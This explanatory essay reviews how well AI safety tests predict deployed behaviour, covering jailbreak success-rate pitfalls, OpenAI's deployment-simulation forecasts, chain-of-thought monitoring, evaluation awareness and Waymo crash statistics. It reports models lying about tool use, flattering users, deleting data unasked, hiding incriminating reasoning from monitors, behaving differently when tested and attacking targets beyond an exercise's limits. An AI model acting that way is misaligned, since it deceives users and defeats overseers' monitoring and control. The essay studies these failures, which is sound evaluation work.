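In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right about 80 per cent of each model's answers. Their figures imply that the grader catches 76 per cent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones. For the second model, these rates are 90 and 30 per cent respectively. The first model's expected score is therefore 46 per cent and the second's is 60 per cent, although the models are equally dangerous.

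This could happen if one model has an unusual way of declining. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which graders frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models, too, Claude performed on par with OpenAI's o3 in a jailbreak scenario once the testers accounted for grading errors.

The errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, and the grader catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless answers. The reported rate will be nearly 6 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the reported failures will be false alarms. If testers know both error rates, they can correct the score by solving the equation for α. To learn those rates, they need people to grade a good sample of answers from each model. Chouldechova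 and colleagues say jailbreaking studies rarely report this.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Kaur argues that the same model will produce different rates with different attacks, scoring rules or sampling, so a rate isn't a property of the model. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing the share of patients alive two years after one treatment with the share alive three years after another would fail the first condition, however accurate both figures were.

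Their main example of this mistake comes from a paper that compared two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2. The first, Generation Exploitation, changes the settings that control how a model picks its words. The second, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The paper reported a success rate of 89 per cent for the first and 31 per cent for the second. But for each request, the first method produced 392 answers and selected the most promising one for grading, while the second produced just one. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one.

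Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Llama 2. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed at around 20 per cent under nearly all the settings. It rose sharply only when they took many answers per request under settings that made the model's output more random. The attack therefore depended on taking many answers as well as on the settings, whereas the original paper had suggested that the settings alone made it work.

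They also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak. At least one of the 50 answers was graded harmful for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other study had reached 88 per cent on the same model, and most had stayed below 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but it suggests that many elaborate attacks did no better than repeating the original request.

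Either way of counting can be appropriate, depending on the risk being assessed. If the concern is a determined attacker with free access to the model, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in many tries. A parent who asks once about a child's fever is affected only by the chance that a single answer is bad. These figures can differ greatly, as Angell and colleagues found when they compared one answer per question with 10,000.

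Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Google DeepMind scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research tasks, then at about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the model much less capable.

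Readers often can't tell which rule the testers used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the attack success rate in papers are often ambiguous and that the published code often omits its calculation. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and, because of this problem, did not count a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the grader was unclear.

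### Why testers still use these scores

Imperfect scores are quick to produce and good for finding common failures. In a post about its automated tests, Anthropic reports that it can put hundreds of prompts to several versions of a model within minutes. Suppose a new version gives a harmful answer to 5 per cent of such prompts, and the grader detects only half of these answers. A test of 200 prompts would still have a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. The developer can then fix the failure before anyone uses the model, without knowing its exact rate in real use.

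A single harmful answer is also useful without a percentage, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism. The prompt can be artificial, as long as a person has checked that the answer is harmful.

Scores are also fairly informative when the same team tests two versions of a model with the same prompts, settings and grader, because many of the biases will then affect both scores in a similar way. This doesn't hold if the change between versions also affects how well the grader works. For example, if developers train the new version to add a warning to every answer, and the grader tends to rate answers with warnings as safer, the new version will score better even if its answers are otherwise just as harmful.

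Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar case for automatically graded question sets, which made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. It says that these are the only tests whose results outsiders can easily compare over time and between companies, and that outsiders can usually read sample questions to see what a score means. More realistic tests may reflect the actual risk more closely, but readers can check little if a company publishes only a summary of them.

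These advantages depend on the score being related to how a model behaves after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that its tests are proxies, but reports that models that scored better on one of them also tended to behave better in production.

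## Do safety tests before release predict how a language model behaves in use?

OpenAI's report that better test scores went with better behaviour in production is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurately a test can forecast behaviour. Measuring that requires making a prediction from the test and comparing it with what the model does after release. Researchers at OpenAI have done this for several models, and a researcher at Spotify has worked out how much evidence a company needs before it can release a change on test scores alone. Both studies link test results to what models write or how users respond, but neither followed people up to count injuries or losses, so they provide little evidence about whether an indicator predicts harm.

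### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that reuses conversations people have already had with an older model:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to that message.
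2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another language model, with fixed instructions, grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

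The researchers applied the method to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

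The main comparison was with OpenAI's standard tests, which use real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Failure rates on these tests are far higher than in ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 21 per cent of the difficult prompts on harassment, but the grader flagged harassment in only 0.06 per cent of its replies in ordinary use. OpenAI warns against treating the test scores as real-world rates.

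A perfect score on these tests could also mislead. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had no failures on the standard test for extremism, yet all three produced some extremist content in use. GPT-5.4 also had no failures on that test, but its rate of extremist content in use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

### Did the simulation beat the standard tests?

Williams and colleagues first checked whether each method could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92 per cent of the time and the standard tests got it right 54 per cent of the time.

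These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for the standard tests, and they cover only the nine content categories that have a standard test. Three of the standard tests' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero, which amounted to predicting no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the standard tests in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the standard tests in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

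Only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome. The simulation was right in all four, and the standard tests in two. For the earlier models, the researchers ran the simulation after the real results were available. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the 20 categories just before giving the 92 per cent figure, so a reader could easily think the figure covers all of them. Across all the categories, including those without a standard test, the simulation was right for 84 per cent of the large changes.

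The researchers also made some of their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. This protects the second set from hindsight, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first.

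The first set predicted rates somewhat better than the standard tests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The difference was clearly significant for the second set (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers found an error in how they had calculated the standard tests' predictions. Correcting it weakened the simulation's advantage (p = 0.047), and they write that this result should not count as confirmation.

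### How far off were the predicted rates?

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
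|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Lying about tools rose threefold, almost exactly as forecast. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

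Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by a factor of two or more, and all five were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety forecast. For example, a company with a limit of 20 in 100,000 for encouraging emotional dependence would have released GPT-5.4 expecting about half that rate, but the actual rate was well above the limit.

The simulation was also no better overall than the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but nobody could have known in advance which categories those would be.

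Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across 60 comparisons. But much of this arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others from one model to the next. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, calculated in the same way, using logarithms.

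The largest errors may be fixable. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release period, most of the large errors remained, so they could not have come from a change in what users were asking. They more likely arose because OpenAI ran the simulated model with different software from the live one, a mismatch it has since corrected. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

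A more basic limit is that OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. It recommends deliberate attacks and other targeted tests for rarer dangers. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it can't show a user and a new model gradually influencing each other for the worse, although early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

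### OpenAI graded its own forecasts

The researchers work for OpenAI, the conversations came from its users, and the grader was GPT-5. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it hides the grader's mistakes. If GPT-5 misses half of all unsafe replies about self-harm, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The automated audit depends on a similar assumption. It found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers calculate that this rules out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000, provided that the audit never misses something that appears at least ten times. Their evidence for this assumption is one past case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The audit might be much worse at noticing subtler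 misbehaviour.

The data also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files, users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and "Temporary Chats", which people may well choose for their most sensitive questions.

In OpenAI's favour, the researchers filed their hypotheses publicly and reported corrections that made their method look worse. They also tried a version that outsiders could run, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. It correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. An outsider could make a rough forecast this way, but would still need OpenAI's data to check it.

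Even with an independent grader, these results would not measure harm. The grader flagged about 4 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies for unsafe help with self-harm, and that rate would be the same whether or not anyone was hurt. Some of those replies may have gone to novelists and some to people in danger.

### When are test scores enough to release a change?

Companies often check a change to a product with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version and compare them with users of the old one. These tests take time, so a company may want to release a change as soon as it improves the score on an offline test, which uses a stored set of tasks. Schultzberg examines when that is justified, using the idea of a trial-level association from medicine. Each past change counts as one trial, with an effect on the offline score and an effect on users.

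The method fits a line to the past changes, after allowing for random error in both measurements. For a new change that raises the offline score by x, the expected effect on users is

m = μ_Y + b(x − μ_S)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the offline score and on users, and b is the slope of the line. If effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around this prediction, the chance that the change does users no good, or makes things worse, is

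Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. A company first chooses the risk it will accept, such as 10 per cent. It releases the change without an A/B test if this chance is at or below the limit, and drops the change if the chance of a benefit is at or below the limit. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test.

In Schultzberg's invented example, a company tests changes to a customer support chatbot. The offline test measures how often the chatbot's replies are correct, and the A/B test measures how often customers' problems are solved. The example sets μ_S = 0.5 percentage points, μ_Y = 0.05, b = 0.093 and σ = 0.216. If a change raises the offline score by 2 points, m is 0.19 and the chance of no benefit is 19 per cent, so the company should run an A/B test. The risk falls to 10 per cent only when the gain reaches 2.94 points. Under this rule, the company would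 release 14 per cent of changes on the offline score alone, drop 6 per cent and test the other 80 per cent. It could therefore make only a fifth of its decisions from offline scores, even though the example assumes a fairly strong association (an R² of 0.6).

Schultzberg then tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the outcome was how many readers clicked. Across 183 tests, the R² was only 0.023. The required gain was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so the rule required an A/B test for every headline.

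This is weak evidence about offline tests in general. People wrote the headlines, and clear headlines often get fewer clicks than teasing ones, so a poor association is not surprising. Schultzberg chose the mismatch to show that precise measurements can fail to predict an outcome, and that the rule prevents us from relying on them when they do.

The past changes also have to be of the same kind as the new one. The paper gives an example in which two groups of changes each show no association between the two measures, but combining them gives an R² of 0.81 because one group has higher average effects on both. A company might see a strong association between scores and behaviour across large model upgrades, then wrongly rely on it to judge a small change to the chatbot's instructions.

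Once a company starts using the rule, it no longer runs A/B tests on the changes it releases directly, so it would not notice if offline gains stopped helping users. Schultzberg recommends still A/B testing a random sample of those changes.

The rule would be hard to use for serious harm. It limits how often a change makes things worse, but does not distinguish a slight decline from a disaster. It also requires data on how users were affected in many past A/B tests (the paper's simulations use between 100 and 400). For rare injuries, even one such test can be too large for a company to run.

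### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a randomised test with real users can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

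OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before release:

- The offline tests generally looked good, including those on the model's behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use.
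- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

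A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI's mistake worse. People tend to enjoy agreement, so a model can earn better ratings because it is more sycophantic, and testing it on more users would only have made the company more confident. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal for the update, so the A/B test partly measured something the model had learned to produce.

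The experts' unease about the model was probably a good reason to delay the update and look for the cause. A delay would have caused little disruption compared with withdrawing the update, and OpenAI agrees that it should have paid the experts more attention. But a vague feeling that a model is off may also be common before releases that turn out well, and OpenAI's account doesn't count such false alarms. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that it is hard to work out what is wrong with a strange model, and that relying on such impressions feels risky when there are hundreds of other signals.

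OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is an imperfect measurement or an expert's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It acknowledged that sycophancy can endanger users' mental health, but its account covers only the model's behaviour and users' ratings, and does not estimate how many people were harmed.

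### How OpenAI tests models now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September, describes a much longer process. OpenAI still uses difficult prompts and deliberate attacks, but now also requires a model to pass a set of behavioural tests before staff can use it widely. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model. After release, an automated monitor checks for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools.

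OpenAI's safety tests before release now include Deployment Simulation. To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Another language model imitated the tools' responses, because letting an untested model act on real files and services would have been dangerous. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks (0.063 per cent). It flagged the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 73 (0.135 per cent).

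The apparent halving of serious misbehaviour from Sol to Astra may not be real, because the monitor may have missed more of Astra's. The monitor judges the models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models would seriously misbehave about equally often.

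There are reasons to think that the improvement is at least partly real. Most of OpenAI's evidence about hidden reasoning comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. A separate test counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. With the instructions that users' versions normally get, Astra caused such an outcome in 3.0 per cent of cases and Sol did so in 8.0 per cent. OpenAI warns that the coding simulation is more informative about risks inside the company than about risks in public use, where people use the model differently.

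### Models that know they are being tested

Language models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may then behave differently, as people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, and this could distort any indicator measured in that test. More prompts or better graders would not correct such a distortion.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test, searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor the model.

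| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 1.2–26.8%* | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

*In tests designed to reveal misbehaviour.

The figures in the top row measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, which doesn't show that it has this in mind during the test. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. All three rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, which is one of the best arguments for the method.

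More recent results are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, but the check removes only the tasks where that awareness appeared in the written reasoning.

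Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions possible tests significantly more often than the company's earlier models. It also says that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of possible tests is significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

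A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity linked to suspecting a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. Tests without this suppression may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. But Anthropic suggests that the model may use the same suspicion to recognise misuse by real people, in which case suppressing it would make the model less safe than it is in normal use.

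A test can also make a model look more reckless than it would be in use, because the model may take risks when it thinks that nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access more explicitly. The institute found that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation.

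If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, these runs overstate the danger. The institute is cautious about that explanation because, in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their limits. It is running more experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicion that targets are fake affects its behavior.

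## How well did early driving tests show that driverless cars were safe?

OpenAI's researchers could compare their forecasts with what a model later wrote, but not with injuries. Researchers who study driverless cars can measure something closer to actual harm, because American companies must report their cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and police keep records of crashes by human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven far enough with nobody at the wheel for researchers to check some of the early evidence against later crashes.

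### How many miles without a death?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate r per mile, their chance of travelling n miles without a death would be (1 − r)ⁿ, the formula for a clean test with miles in place of sessions. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for n gives

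n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have had a 98.6 per cent chance of covering 1.3 million miles without a death.

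Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles with no deaths. A developer can instead allow for some deaths and compare death rates, but this takes many more miles. RAND estimated that showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair, but an exact calculation raises the figure to about 6.4 billion.

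Injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million driverless miles without an injury would be enough to rule out a rate that high.

### What developers measured in the meantime

Because the cars had driven so few miles, developers and regulators relied on intermediate indicators. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues) calls these leading measures, as opposed to lagging measures such as crashes.

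The best-known indicator is the disengagement, in which a car being tested stops driving itself and a human takes over. California requires companies to report each year any disengagements in which the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

This ranking was not a good guide to safety. Each company decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety, and a company with cautious test drivers would look worse than one whose drivers waited to see what happened. Some companies tested on busy city streets and others on quiet suburban roads. The reports also left out testing in other states.

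Most disengagements would not have led to a crash. Google, whose project later became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements in California between September 2014 and November 2015. Its engineers simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and the car hit something in 13 cases.

In 2022, General Motors' Cruise reported a disengagement about every 96,000 miles, and Waymo reported one about every 17,000. The next year, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. One crash can't show which company was safer, but the disengagement figures would have been a poor reason to prefer Cruise. Testing whether disengagement rates predict safety would require comparing many companies' rates with their later crash rates without a driver. That is hard because companies other than Waymo don't have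 to disclose comparable mileage, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

The evidence is better for hard braking and other signs of a near miss, though it comes from human drivers. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which filmed ordinary Americans driving, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) found that crashes and near-crashes tended to rise and fall together, although near-crashes understated how much some conditions add to the risk of a crash. Simons-Morton and colleagues (2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers and found a correlation of 0.60 between their rate of sudden manoeuvres, such as hard braking, and their combined rate of crashes and near-crashes. Most of those events were near-crashes, however, so the correlation was largely between one indicator and another.

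These associations come from comparing human drivers, and they may not hold for software. A teenager who often brakes hard is probably not paying attention. A driverless car may brake hard because it is programmed to be cautious, which could protect a pedestrian but cause the car behind to hit it.

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of two seconds. If both cars are going at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even when the rear car is dangerously close. The same value also means different things for different drivers, because two seconds leaves a computer more time to brake than it leaves a person, who first has to notice the danger. Time to collision therefore probably fails Prentice's condition when computers are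 compared with people.

Some researchers use the closest misses to extrapolate to crashes, much as Jones and colleagues extrapolated with language models. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) did this at junctions with traffic lights in Indiana, measuring how close each miss was by the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. Their estimates showed a promising relationship with past crashes but were imprecise.

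### Simulated crashes

Waymo's engineers also used simulation to estimate what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al.) reported 18 real contacts with other vehicles or objects in more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, and another 29 in simulation. According to VentureBeat, Waymo used factors such as the speed and angle of impact to judge how serious each simulated crash would have been.

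Estimating what would have happened without each takeover is more informative than counting disengagements, because it discards takeovers that made no difference. But the result depends on the company's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Only 65,000 of the miles were driverless. Average human drivers in Phoenix would have about 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, so having no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

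In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive because software can avoid many fatal crashes just by eliminating speeding and drunk driving. Replaying old crashes also can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

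The later record suggests that the simulations were right that Waymo's software is better at not causing crashes than at avoiding the ones other drivers cause. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 72 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, and they were in two. They would also have been in 169 rear-end crashes, where the other driver is often the one who fails to stop, and they were in 88. The simulations covered fatal crashes, though, and most of the real crashes were much less serious.

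### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver ("rider-only" miles) by the end of June 2026. The table compares the cars' crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published figures, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

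| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |

An earlier estimate from far fewer miles was very close to today's figure. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, analysed 7.14 million rider-only miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three in all. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives the reduction in the published version of that study as 80 per cent. With only three crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, but even the top of that range was well below the human rate. About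 7 million miles were therefore enough to support a claim about injuries, but far too few to support one about deaths.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo's comparison group is an external control. Its researchers take crashes from police records and mileage from state data, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

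The human benchmarks for Waymo count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash that one of its own cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the human rate of crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.

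Minor crashes are the hardest to compare. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers usually don't report minor scrapes. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries are not reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

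Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. Counting only crashes of this kind, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and human drivers had 4.06.

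The result depends heavily on those judgements. If 22 per cent of Waymo's own reports qualified, counting all of them would give a rate of about 5.8 per million, higher than the human rate. Injury crashes leave less room for judgement, and for those IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent.

The two analyses agree much less about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, its best result among the three cities with the most miles. IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, its worst result of the three. The analyses cover different outcomes and years, which may explain some of the gap. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood may explain more. Its human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own cars have similar rates in both cities (0.67 and 0.56). Either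 Waymo's cars handle San Francisco's difficult streets unusually well, or the benchmark overstates how difficult those streets are.

Speed, weather and time of day also affect the comparison with human drivers. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed usually do less damage. Waymo's cities get little snow. Its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

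The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of newer cars. Better safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference, but some drivers of newer cars were presumably drunk or distracted too.

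Waymo benefits from favorable results, and its employees wrote most of the studies. However, journals have reviewed the main papers, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is the best independent check so far, but it also relies on mileage figures and crash reports from Waymo.

These objections could reduce the estimated benefit but are unlikely to remove it. The estimated human injury rate would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than average, and none of the known problems seems nearly that large. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure people less often than average drivers do on the surface streets where the cars operate. It doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver, or that they would be as safe on an icy road.

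### What is still too rare to judge

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. Its 271 million miles almost match RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. *Data*, an article about Waymo's Phoenix service, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one belongs in the total.

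At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's mileage. Even if there had been only one, human drivers would have one or none over the same distance about a fifth of the time. Waymo would need about 435 million miles with only one death to rule out the national rate. That rate is a rough comparison because it includes freeways and country roads.

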